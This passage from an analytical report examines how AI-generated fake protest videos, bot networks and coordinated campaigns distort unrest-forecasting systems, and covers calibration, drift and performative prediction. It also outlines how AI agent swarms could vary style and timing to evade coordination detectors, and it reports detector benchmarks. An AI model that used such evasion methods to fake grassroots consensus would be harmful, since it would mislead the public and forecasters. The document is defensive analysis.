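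Most of the videos followed a template. A crowd waves flags, angry about something vague such as "the state of the country", while a reporter holds a microphone with a real broadcaster's logo. The video ends with a question for viewers, such as which city they are watching from. In a Portuguese example, the logo belonged to the public broadcaster RTP, which told Euronews that the woman shown as its reporter did not work there. That video also showed a building where the river Tagus should be.

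That question could cause trouble for a forecasting system because it prompts thousands of real people to name real cities under a video of a fake protest. Software that reads the comments would find genuine accounts, anger about politics and a list of place names. The query-expansion model, which looks for clusters of protest-related posts in one area, could easily mistake this for a movement growing in several cities. The planned-protest model is less likely to make this error because a vague complaint with no date contains nothing for it to extract.

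TikTok had labelled the videos as AI-generated, but as Wannenmacher points out, such a label does not tell viewers whether the protest took place. Some may assume the demonstration was real and only the pictures were artificial. Ignoring all talk of protest in these countries would not have helped either, because according to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*, there were real protests in Europe during the same weeks, including some against Germany's AfD party after it won a state election by a landslide.

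Similar videos have circulated on Facebook in Britain. Full Fact's *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026) examined one that showed a large crowd with England flags and police at the edges. Google's detector found the invisible watermark that the company's AI tools add to their output, and some of the protesters appeared suddenly from nowhere. Two months later, Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) examined another, which showed people marching with British and English flags and a man saying, "The mainstream media refuses to show you this."

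That line gives viewers a reason to believe in a march that no newspaper has covered. Lack of coverage is one of the simplest signs that a large protest did not happen, but the script presents it as evidence of a cover-up. An automated system could still treat the lack of coverage as evidence against the march, but only after newspapers have had time to report a march, which is too late for a same-day forecast.

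Old footage, like the clips that people relabelled during the French unrest, can have a similar effect. The fact-checkers in all these cases tested videos, not forecasting systems. Their work shows that phantom protests are common and reach large audiences, but not how many false warnings they cause.

### When a fake call brings a real crowd

A fake call to protest can still predict a real protest. A Facebook page called Heart of Texas advertised a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" outside the Islamic Da'wah Center in Houston at noon on 21 May 2016. Another page, United Muslims of America, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same place and time. According to PolitiFact, the Senate Intelligence Committee linked both pages to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake accounts for the Kremlin, and nearly 15,000 people saw the advertisements.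 The Texas Tribune (2017) reports that protesters turned up on the day.

The advertisements probably did not draw everyone who came. Houston Press mentions a group of only about 10 people at the event. Chris Martin, a counter-protester, told San Antonio Current that Houston residents had organised the counter-protest because they were worried about the anti-Islam rally. Martin never saw the Russian page's event, but a friend had shared a local person's invitation with the same name, place and time. Martin can speak only for part of the crowd, but the account suggests that a fake call to protest on one side can provoke a genuine response on the other.

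In Houston, the planned-protest model would have found a date, a place and a reason, and issued a correct warning. A system that removed every post from a fake account would have lost the Russian announcements and had to rely on the local one. The important question for a forecaster is how often people turn up after fake calls compared with genuine ones, and one case is not enough to answer it. Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that the same Russian operation had created 129 events and that about 62,500 users had said they would attend one, but the company did not know how many of the events took place.

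Automated accounts can also pass on accurate information. Forelle and colleagues found that Venezuelan political bots in 2015 promoted innocuous political events more than they attacked opponents or spread falsehoods. When a bot announces a real rally, the post is inauthentic only because it is automated.

### What extra false alarms do to a warning

Fake content can therefore add false alarms and, if it brings people out, real protests too. As a made-up example, suppose a system covers 10,000 city-days, with protests on 1% of them. It warns of 70% of the protests and also gives a warning on 2% of the quiet days. In the second column, fake posts raise the share of quiet days with a warning to 6%. In the third, they also double the number of protests.

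| | Without fakes | More false alarms | More false alarms and twice as many protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-days with a protest | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Correct warnings | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| City-days without a protest | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,800 |
| False alarms | 198 | 594 | 588 |
| All warnings | 268 | 664 | 728 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 26% | 10.5% | 19% |

An increase in the false-alarm rate from 2% to 6% cuts the precision of the warnings by more than half, because quiet days are much more common than protests. The analyst also has to read about two and a half times as many warnings. Recall stays at 70%, so someone who looked only at the share of protests caught would miss the problem.

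The third column shows that a fake signal can still carry some information, but it does not restore the original precision. Protests would have to become almost three times as common to do that, because false alarms have tripled. Nothing in the Indonesian, Indian or French cases suggests an effect that large.

Users could raise the threshold for a warning. If this brought false alarms back to 2% of quiet days but cut the share of protests caught to 40%, the system would give 40 correct warnings and 198 false alarms. Precision would be about 17%, compared with 26% originally, and the system would miss 30 more protests than it did originally.

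### Voices that only look independent

Forecasters trust a signal more when several sources agree. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a protest in a city on Friday, and a post predicting one is three times as likely to appear if the protest is really coming. Each independent post then multiplies the odds by three, so one post raises the chance to about 3% and five raise it to about 71%. If one person wrote all five, they are no stronger evidence than a single post, and the chance is still about 3%. A model that assumes the posts are independent will put it at about 71%.

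EMBERS combines five models. If the same fake campaign reaches the volume-based, cascade and query-expansion models, all three may issue a warning, but their agreement adds no evidence that unrest is coming. A system would also count copies of one video on different platforms as reports from separate sources. Maldita.es found that people had translated the fake protest videos and reposted them on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube.

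News-based models are less exposed to fake accounts, but they depend on a similar assumption about outlets. The false name in the Southport case spread through a website that looked like a news channel, and the Portuguese TikTok video copied its design from two real broadcasters. Software that counts how many outlets report something could count a copy, an imitation and the original as three reports. Language models that search for news have this problem too. Running the model ten times and averaging the answers reduces random errors, but it does not help if all ten runs retrieve the same false article.

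AI could make it much harder to detect accounts that only appear to be independent. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about groups of AI agents that coordinate covertly, enter communities and create the appearance of agreement. Their 2025 draft of the paper contrasts these groups with older bot networks, which repeated one script. Detectors look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. One operator could avoid this similarity by running thousands of AI characters that write in different styles, post at different hours and answer the people who reply to them. The agents could also test many versions of a message and keep the ones that get the most response. A volume-based model would count these characters as thousands of unconnected people who had come to the same view.

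In their *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues warn about what AI agents could do, but they do not report how many swarms exist or what any of them achieved. They acknowledge in the draft that field experiments have found modest attitude shifts at most, and that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 operation, which had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labour and blunt messages limited that operation and that language models remove those limits, which is plausible but untested.

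The networks that investigators have exposed so far are cruder. Maldita.es noticed TikTok accounts with nearly identical names, the same creation dates and the same profile pictures. Because better networks would be harder to expose, these cases are weak evidence that none exist, and forecasters cannot yet estimate how much independence their data have lost.

### When the past stops being a guide

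Drift is a change over time in the relation between signals and events, which makes a model trained on past data inaccurate. If fake accounts add three units to a signal that has a weight of 0.7 in the volume-based model, the model's estimated odds of unrest rise about eightfold, and a 1% chance becomes about 7.5%. The model correctly applies the weight it learned, but the posts no longer have the same relation to unrest as they did in the training data.

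Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of drift, and it involved no fake posts. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms, a week or two before the official figures came out. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with past figures and kept the 45 that together fit best. The system underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, Google revised it, and it then began to overestimate. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the official level. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that it had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from official figures a couple of weeks old would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

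Lazer's team thought changes to Google's search page were a likely cause. Google had started to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, which probably led more people to search for flu. Social media companies often make similar changes to their products. A new rule about which posts to recommend can make people post more about protests even if they are no angrier than before.

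The same researchers warned that the better people become at monitoring public signals, the more tempting it is to manipulate those signals. Official flu figures came out every week, so anyone could see the error in Flu Trends growing. Forecasters of unrest get less feedback. In a city with four protests a year, they have only four chances a year to notice that their model misses protests, and they may need several years to tell model drift from bad luck.

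Retraining the model on newer data helps, but if most of the posts in that data are fake, the model will learn to give posts less weight and will then miss protests that only posts could have revealed. Its results would move towards those EMBERS had with social media removed.

### A polluted event record

Retraining also assumes that the record of past events is accurate. A false alarm recorded as a real protest inflates both measured precision and measured recall. In the example of 10,000 city-days, the system gives 664 warnings after the fakes arrive, of which 70 are right. Suppose the fakes also fool the people or software compiling the record, so that 100 of the false alarms are recorded as real protests. Measured precision is then 170 out of 664, or about 26%, the same as before the fakes. Measured recall rises from 70% to 85%, because the system appears to have caught 170 of the 200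 recorded protests. Evaluators would see an improvement, although the system's true precision is 10.5%.

Fake content can also damage future forecasts, even those from EMBERS's history-only baseline, which doesn't use posts. If its event history included two marches that never happened, dated within three months of each other and with the same place, reason, group and weekday, it would forecast a third. Fake videos that follow a template make such a repetition more likely.

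It is unclear how often this happens. Records compiled by software are the most exposed, and their problems predate generative AI. In 2016, Wei Wang, Naren Ramakrishnan and two colleagues wrote in *Science* that the two most prominent databases of this kind had major weaknesses in reliability and validity. News organisations can also introduce errors themselves. The two French channels that mislabelled footage from Albania soon corrected their reports, but software that had already collected the first version might have missed the correction.

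Exaggerated protests may be a bigger problem than invented ones. Euronews reported, for example, that AI-generated videos of farmers spread in January 2026 while real farmers were protesting. A coder who saw both the fake videos and the real protests would be right to record a protest but could easily get its size wrong. That error matters for models like Oswald's that forecast the number or scale of protests, and for anyone who treats large protests as a separate category.

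### When the data disappear

Even a model that handles fake content well needs a supply of posts. Twitter used to let anyone collect a sample of public tweets for free, and from 2021 approved academics could collect up to 10 million tweets a month from its full archive. Li and colleagues gathered their 2.5 million tweets about Black Lives Matter this way. In February 2023 the company announced the end of free access, which its owner, Elon Musk, said bot scammers and "opinion manipulators" were abusing. The cheapest paid option at first allowed 10,000 tweets a month for $100, so Li and colleagues' dataset would have taken more than 20 years to collect. A system like EMBERS would have needed access costing tens of thousands of dollars a month.

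Facebook's data became harder to get as well. In August 2024 its parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that had shown journalists and researchers which posts were spreading on public pages and groups. The tool's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers at universities and non-profits, which excludes most newsrooms and companies. European law gives some researchers a right to request platform data, but a forecasting system needs a continuous feed.

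A lost feed can do more harm than a noisy one if nobody notices the loss. A volume-based model that suddenly receives no tweets will calculate a low chance of unrest, because it treats zero posts as a sign of a calm day.

Platforms also delete fake content. TikTok removed the protest videos and accounts that Euronews had analysed, as Faktenfackel notes, and X suspended most of the coordinated Chinese-language accounts. Old posts downloaded to test a new model will therefore include less fake content than a live system would have received, so the model will perform better in the test than it would have in use.

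Researchers can also no longer update what they know about bots. Their measurements of protest talk and coordinated accounts come mostly from Twitter between 2015 and 2020. Di Marco and colleagues caution that results from Twitter may not apply to other platforms and note that detailed data on how posts spread remain scarce. Many of the fake protests of 2026 were videos on TikTok and Facebook, where forecasters cannot assume that bots are as marginal as they were in the Yellow Vest discussion.

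## What would well-calibrated warnings require?

A warning system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often unrest follows. A city council can plan around warnings marked 30% if protests follow about 30% of them, even though most come to nothing. Fake posts, new platform rules and lost data feeds can all make a system's probabilities inaccurate.

### Measuring the quality of a probability

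The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability in forecast i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating anything other than their best estimate (Siegert, 2013, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*).

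Weak warning systems can get good Brier scores when events are rare. Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a riot each day, and a system always forecasts 1%. Its expected score is 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099, about an eighth of the 0.081 that superforecasters scored on ForecastBench (lower is better). A system that always forecast 0% would have an expected score of 0.01. Neither system would help anyone work out when to expect a riot. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that always forecasting the correct base rate b earns an expected score of b(1 − b), so Brier scores are not comparable across questions with different base rates.

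Calibration alone can also mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of the favourites won rather than one in ten, but it is much more useful. It also has a better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099.

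To see where a score comes from, take all the forecasts that share a stated probability p, and let f be the share of them that came true. Their average squared error is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p², which equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the error from stating the wrong probability. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the remaining algebra, which splits the average of the second term across all groups into two parts and gives:

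Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

In a made-up example, a system forecasts the chance of a protest for 1,000 city-days, 40 of which have one. It gives 800 of them a 1% chance, and 8 of those (1%) have a protest. It gives the other 200 a 30% chance, but only 32 of those (16%) have a protest.

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | The gap between stated and actual rates | 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.01)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.16)² | 0.0039 |
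| Resolution (higher is better) | How far each group's actual rate is from the overall rate | 0.8 × (0.01 − 0.04)² + 0.2 × (0.16 − 0.04)² | 0.0036 |
| Uncertainty | How variable the events are, whatever the forecast | 0.04 × 0.96 | 0.0384 |

The Brier score is 0.0387. A system that forecast a 4% chance of protest every day would score 0.0384, which is slightly better. The real system picked out days on which protests were 16 times as common as on the rest, but it overstated the risk on those days so much that it lost all the benefit.

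### Skill against a baseline

A skill score shows how much a system improves on a simple baseline:

Skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that is no better than the baseline. The system in the example has a skill of about −0.008, so it is slightly worse than the base rate.

A warning system's measured skill depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *Pachinko Prediction* (Tuke, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) estimated the probability of protests in eight Australian cities from tweets that mentioned future dates. Protests took place on 57 of 209 days in Melbourne and 5 of 208 in Darwin. Based on the paper's counts, a forecaster who gave each city its own average rate every day would have a skill of about 6% over one who used a single rate for all eight, just from knowing that big cities have more protests.

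A fair baseline uses what a user could already know, such as the city's usual rate of unrest for the time of year. Tuke and colleagues could rank days by risk about as well using only the city and the month as using only tweets. Combining the two did slightly better. They did not measure calibration, so their results do not show whether unrest occurred on 30% of the days given a 30% risk. ACLED displays each of its conflict forecasts beside a moving average for the same area, and users can set the length of that average, so they can easily compare the forecast with a baseline.

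MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that skill scores do not make forecasts of different sets of events fully comparable. He also argues that forecasters' rewards should be proportional to their scores. If a bonus depends on passing a fixed target, a forecaster just short of it may do better by gambling on extreme probabilities than by stating their best estimate. IARPA set fixed yearly targets for EMBERS, including one for its probability score, and a buyer who did the same today could tempt forecasters to gamble this way.

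### Recalibration, and why drift defeats it

If a system's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, its operators can correct them without changing the underlying model:

1. Collect past forecasts whose outcomes are now known, leaving out any that the team used to train the model.
2. Compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.
3. Fit a curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one.
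4. Apply the curve to new forecasts, and refit it every week or month on a rolling window of recent outcomes.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists the standard ways to fit the curve. Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. Platt scaling uses a logistic curve, which needs only two numbers. A common version is:

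log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q the corrected one. In the example above, a is about −0.99 and b about 0.78. The curve leaves 1% unchanged, lowers 30% to 16%, and would lower 50% to about 27%. These corrections lower the Brier score from 0.0387 to 0.0348 and raise skill from −0.8% to about 9%. Resolution doesn't change, because the system still singles out the same 200 days. Recalibration cannot make a system better at telling risky days from quiet ones. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses the term "calibeating" for gaining calibration in this way without losing the forecaster's expertise.

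The method works only if recent outcomes are a good guide to the next few weeks. After the forecast date passes, human coders may need several weeks to check the news and update the event record. Suppose outcomes are recorded 45 days after each forecast is made, and the operators refit the curve on forecasts from the last 60 days. Only the oldest quarter of those forecasts will have recorded outcomes. If a network of fake accounts began posting 30 days ago, none of those outcomes come from the period it affected, and the new curve corrects for conditions that no longer exist.

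*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) also shows mathematically that correcting for late outcomes helps only when the delay is short compared with the window. A longer window includes more outcomes, but also more old ones. In tests that included flu and weather data, *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that accuracy fell as outcomes arrived later. The inputs, however, arrived on time and could immediately show that conditions had changed.

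Operators also need to know why the probabilities are wrong. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) propose looking for the cause before recalibrating medical risk models. If fewer protests follow an unrest system's warnings than it predicted, fake posts may be inflating the counts, coders may have stopped covering a province, or officials may be heading off the protests. Lowering every probability would be a reasonable stopgap for fake posts but would make things worse in the other two cases.

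### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a system marks some warnings 30%, but only 20% come true. How many resolved warnings would an evaluator need to detect this? The standard formula is:

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the stated rate and p₁ is the true rate. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of wrongly faulting a well-calibrated system, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the two rates. If the stated rate is 0.30 and the true rate is 0.20, n is about 150 warnings. With only 20 warnings, the evaluator would expect 6 to come true at the stated rate and 4 at the true rate, a difference that chance could easily produce.

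Those 150 warnings must all give unrest a probability of about 30%. A system that issues five such warnings a month would take two and a half years to produce them. If unrest actually followed 25% of these warnings, the evaluator would need about 640 of them.

The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent, but protests often come in national waves. If warnings came in groups of ten, and outcomes within a group had a correlation of 0.3, 150 warnings would provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones. Hundreds of resolved warnings from one month of French protests could be closer to a single case than to hundreds of independent ones.

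Comparing two systems also requires many questions. MacKay calculates that, on evenly balanced questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are always off by ten percentage points has about a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions. The chance falls to about 2% over 400 questions.

Outbreaks of unrest linked to AI are far too rare for this kind of check. Even at ten clear cases a year, reaching 150 would take 15 years, and the tools for making fakes would have changed many times by then. So nobody can currently verify a claim that a system gives calibrated probabilities for AI-driven unrest.

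### Pooling, ranges and abnormal feeds

Evaluators can make better use of a small number of outcomes by pooling them across places. Suppose warnings marked 30% come true 20% of the time nationally, but in Perth 5 out of 10 have come true. Ten warnings are too few to justify a rate of 50%, but ignoring them would waste information. Evaluators can combine the two rates by adding 40 hypothetical warnings to Perth's record, 8 of them correct to match the national rate. Perth's estimate is then 13 out of 50, or 26%, and its own record counts for more as local outcomes accumulate. Tuke and colleagues similarly used protest rates from all eight cities as the starting point for each one.

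Pooling data from different places works badly when the same signal goes with a different chance of protest in each. Sydney and Melbourne are about the same size, but on days with 25 or fewer relevant tweets, Sydney had only two protests and Melbourne had many. The Melbourne protesters often came from small groups, such as pathology staff and the families of veterans, who probably organised elsewhere. A curve fitted to both cities would overestimate the chance of protest on quiet Twitter days in Sydney and underestimate it in Melbourne.

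Operators can give a range when they forecast the number of protests. For its conflict forecasts, ACLED borrows from conformal prediction, a technique that bases the range on a model's past errors. ACLED simulates how the model would have performed in earlier periods, sorts the errors, and finds the limits that contain, say, 95% of them. If those limits are 5 events too high and 9 too low, a forecast of 12 events has a range of 7 to 21.

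This works only if future errors resemble past ones. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, describe adaptive versions that adjust the confidence level as the data change. For example, if actual counts fall outside the 95% range more than 5% of the time, the method widens the range. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that earlier adaptive methods respond slowly because they leave old errors unchanged, and proposes recalculating them as new data arrive. These methods can also adjust only after outcomes are known. Basarkar and colleagues add that real data often include countries that have been in the same state, such as peace, throughout their recorded history. Past errors from such a country provide almost no information about how wrong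 a forecast could be when that state changes.

Operators can notice that a feed looks abnormal before outcomes are known by checking every hour whether post volume has jumped or fallen to zero, how many accounts are new, and how many posts are nearly identical. On an abnormal day they could move the forecast towards the base rate. If the model gives 30%, the base rate is 4% and the operators give the model a quarter of the weight, the published figure is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 4%, or 10.5%.

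Real uprisings look abnormal too, so a rule like this would have weakened the warnings in Brazil in June 2013, just when they mattered most. A better approach would be to publish both figures, explain why they differ, and use past surges, real and fake, to decide how much weight to give the model.

### When a warning changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of unrest can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a system forecasts unrest on Saturday at a march over teachers' unpaid wages. After the warning, the police may deploy and the crowd may stay at home. The government may pay the teachers on Thursday, or the organisers may hear of the warning and move the march to Sunday. In all three cases the warning counts as a false alarm, even if there would have been unrest on Saturday without it.

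Doctors have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, many of them recover, and the model then appears to overestimate the risk.

Suppose a system issues 100 warnings at 60%, and 60 protests would follow if officials did nothing. Officials act on 50 of the warnings and prevent half of the 30 protests that would have followed them, so only 45 protests take place. An evaluator concludes that the system is overconfident, and recalibration lowers its 60% warnings to 45%. Officials who act only on warnings above 50% then stop acting, and the number of protests rises back to 60.

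Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Such a prediction can make itself come true: a bank that charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely. Riot police sent because of a warning could anger a peaceful crowd, or people could learn from a published warning where to gather. The researchers note that performative effects look like drift to anyone who ignores them, and that the usual response is to retrain the model. They prove that repeated retraining settles down if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the world; otherwise it may never settle.

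Police decisions can easily break that condition. Suppose a city has a 40% chance of a riot without extra police and a 10% chance with them, and it sends them whenever the forecast is 20% or more. The system forecasts 40%, the city sends extra police, and riots occur 10% of the time. After retraining, the system forecasts 10%, the city doesn't send extra police, and riots occur 40% of the time, so the next version forecasts 40% again. No single forecast can match the riot rate, because a forecast of 20% or more leads to a rate of 10%, and a lower one leads to a rate of 40%.

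The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because forecasts change the outcomes they predict, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. Later scholars replied that a forecast can match the outcome it causes if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. For example, suppose a riot has a 40% chance of happening without a warning, and each point of forecast risk leads the police to send enough officers to cut that chance by one point. A forecast of 20% would then be exactly right.

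*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) goes further and proves that calibrated forecasts are always possible, even without a smooth response, if the forecaster can choose between numbers at random. But it also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In the police example, the system could forecast just above 20% on a random two-thirds of days and just below 20% on the rest. Riots would occur on 10% of the first group of days and 40% of the second, or 20% overall. An evaluator who grouped these forecasts together would find perfect calibration, even though the police were in effect deploying at random.

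Good calibration after officials start to use a warning system can be a bad sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a study of medical models, shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has changed nothing, and so is useless for decisions.

One remedy is to withhold some forecasts from anyone who could act on them. The system stores these forecasts with a time stamp, and evaluators score them later. This measures how good the forecasts are when they have no influence. The risk is that a withheld forecast turns out to be about a deadly riot that a warning could have helped prevent. Withholding forecasts is easier to justify in a trial period before officials start to use the system, or in cities where no agency receives its warnings.

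The other remedy is to log who received each warning, when, and what they did, including meetings with organisers, bans, police deployments and concessions. The log should also record changes the organisers made, so that evaluators can recognise a march that moved to Sunday. In the example of 100 warnings, the log would show that protests followed 30 of the 50 warnings that nobody acted on, exactly 60%, and 15 of the 50 that officials acted on. The forecasts were well calibrated, and where officials acted, the response seems to have halved the number of protests.

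This reading assumes that the two groups of warnings were alike beforehand. Officials are more likely to act on a warning when something outside the system, such as a tip from a union, makes it credible, so the warnings they don't act on may be the weaker ones. The log should therefore record why officials acted as well as what they did. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) formalizes the same distinction between outcomes with a system in use and outcomes without it.

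### Deciding when to act

A calibrated probability lets users set their own threshold. If an action costs C and would avert a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability p satisfies:

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

Suppose extra staff and barriers cost 50,000 and would avert 1 million in damage if unrest occurred. They are worth deploying when the probability of unrest exceeds 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 5%. At a forecast of 8%, they would avert 80,000 in damage on average, which is more than they cost. If they worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 10%.

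The calculation goes wrong if the probabilities are wrong. If the city acts on 100 warnings of 8% and the forecasts are accurate, it spends 5 million and averts 8 million in damage. If only 4% of the warnings would have come true, it spends the same and averts 4 million. Fake posts that inflate the forecasts can therefore make the city lose money even when it applies the rule correctly.

Different actions also need different thresholds, but a system that issues only yes-or-no warnings applies one threshold for everybody. Asking a hospital to keep a few more nurses on call might cost 5,000, so in the same city it would be worth doing when the probability of unrest is above 0.5%. Cancelling a festival at a cost of 400,000 would be worth doing only above 40%.

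The cost estimate should include harm to people other than the user. For example, a heavy police presence can frighten people away from a peaceful, lawful march, and that harm doesn't appear in the police budget. If the city valued it at 250,000, adding it to a deployment cost of 50,000 would bring the total to 300,000 and raise the threshold from 5% to 30%. There is no agreed way to put a price on this harm, but leaving it out has the same effect as valuing it at zero.

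Silent forecasts do the least harm near the threshold, where acting and not acting have nearly the same expected loss. Withholding a random half of the warnings in that range gives evaluators two groups of warnings that differ only by chance.

### Why the question should be about unrest

A forecaster should predict whether unrest will occur rather than whether AI will cause it. Barriers and broken shop windows cost the same whether a deepfake or a real video drew the crowd. Predicting all unrest also gives the forecaster many more outcomes to check the forecasts against, since weekly forecasts for 100 cities produce 5,200 results a year.

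Errors in the event record do much more damage when events are very rare. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1–5% when software decides the outcomes of forecasting questions. If AI caused unrest on one of 10,000 city-days, and the software wrongly recorded a case on 1% of the others, the record would contain about 100 false cases and one real one. A model trained on that record would mostly learn to predict the software's mistakes.

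Evidence about fakes still belongs in the forecast. An AI-generated video that is spreading fast in a tense city may raise the chance of a protest, and if many accounts are fake, the post count may deserve less weight. This evidence also matters for choosing a response, because a quick public correction might help against a false rumour but would do nothing about unpaid wages. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend that intelligence analysts combine probabilities and carefully structured questions with their existing methods, such as scenario planning. A warning could likewise pair a probability of unrest, which evaluators can score, with a separate analyst's note on which posts look fake and how far they have spread.

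## Can a warning system be made hard to manipulate?

Many fakes distort forecasts by accident, as when people invent protests on TikTok to earn money. Others may come from people who know about a warning system and want to distort its forecasts on purpose. *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warned that scam messages could easily flip predictions that rely on social media. Manipulators can have several aims, and a defence against one can make another easier to achieve.

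| Aim | Who might want it | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm | Someone who wants to discredit the system or keep police busy | Precision falls and users stop trusting warnings |
| A hidden mobilisation | A group that wants to surprise the police | Recall falls |
| A corrupted event record | Supporters who want their movement to look bigger | The next model learns from events that never happened |
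| An overreaction by police | Opponents of a lawful march who hope for a ban | One false warning harms peaceful people |

If operators delete every post that looks suspicious, false alarms become harder to cause, but the software will also delete some genuine calls to protest, which helps anyone who wants to hide a mobilisation. A single false warning at the right moment may be enough to make the police overreact, so a system with excellent yearly scores could still be abused this way.

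### Finding coordinated accounts

Software looks for coordination by comparing pairs of accounts. It may check whether two accounts post the same text or link within an hour, or repeatedly post at the same moments. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) tested time windows of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. Cinelli and colleagues compared the posts that each pair of accounts had retweeted, giving more weight to obscure posts because two people are less likely to share one by coincidence. They then kept the 1% of links between accounts with the highest similarity and classed every account with such a link as coordinated. This kind of cut-off labels some accounts as coordinated even when there is no campaign.

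Researchers rarely know which real accounts belong to a campaign, so they can't easily check methods for detecting campaigns. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) got around this in *TeleTwin* by adding invented campaigns to archived data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. A language model wrote posts for 5 to 20 invented channels, mixing ordinary news with a fictional claim. The researchers never published these posts. They scored each detector by AUC, which measures how well it ranked the invented channels above the real ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

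| What the detector looks for | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect when channels copied one another | 0.36–0.53 when each channel used its own wording |
| Posts at the same time | 0.95–0.97 when channels posted within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 when they posted over six hours |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 for vague claims |
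| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day per channel | 0.87–0.94 at one vague post a day |

The meaning detector turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its content, so it can match a Russian post with its English translation. It worked very well against busy campaigns. It was of little practical use against quiet ones, despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, because on average no more than one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

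To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest quiet campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels. With 10 campaign channels among roughly 195 real ones, that means 8 correct flags and about 32 wrong ones. It wrongly flagged about 30% of channels that offered alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that looks for similar words, tested during the June 2025 war, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some of these groups were small (only eight channels were Israeli), but a system that discarded flagged posts could easily undercount protests by one community more than another.

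A further problem for forecasting unrest is that real protest movements coordinate too. A union may ask 5,000 members to post the same call at noon, and the planned-protest model in EMBERS searches for exactly that kind of call. Cinelli and colleagues note that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. Di Marco and colleagues add that people often act alike without any plan, for instance when a hashtag goes viral.

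A detector can also mistake people who believe a campaign's claims for members of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model played 100 real channels, and let some of them read the campaign's posts. In each run, 10 to 15 of these channels repeated the campaign's claims in their own words, and the meaning detector then flagged many of them as campaign members. If real people behaved the same way, a filter would delete posts from people whom the fake campaign had persuaded and who might now join a protest.

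### Judging single accounts

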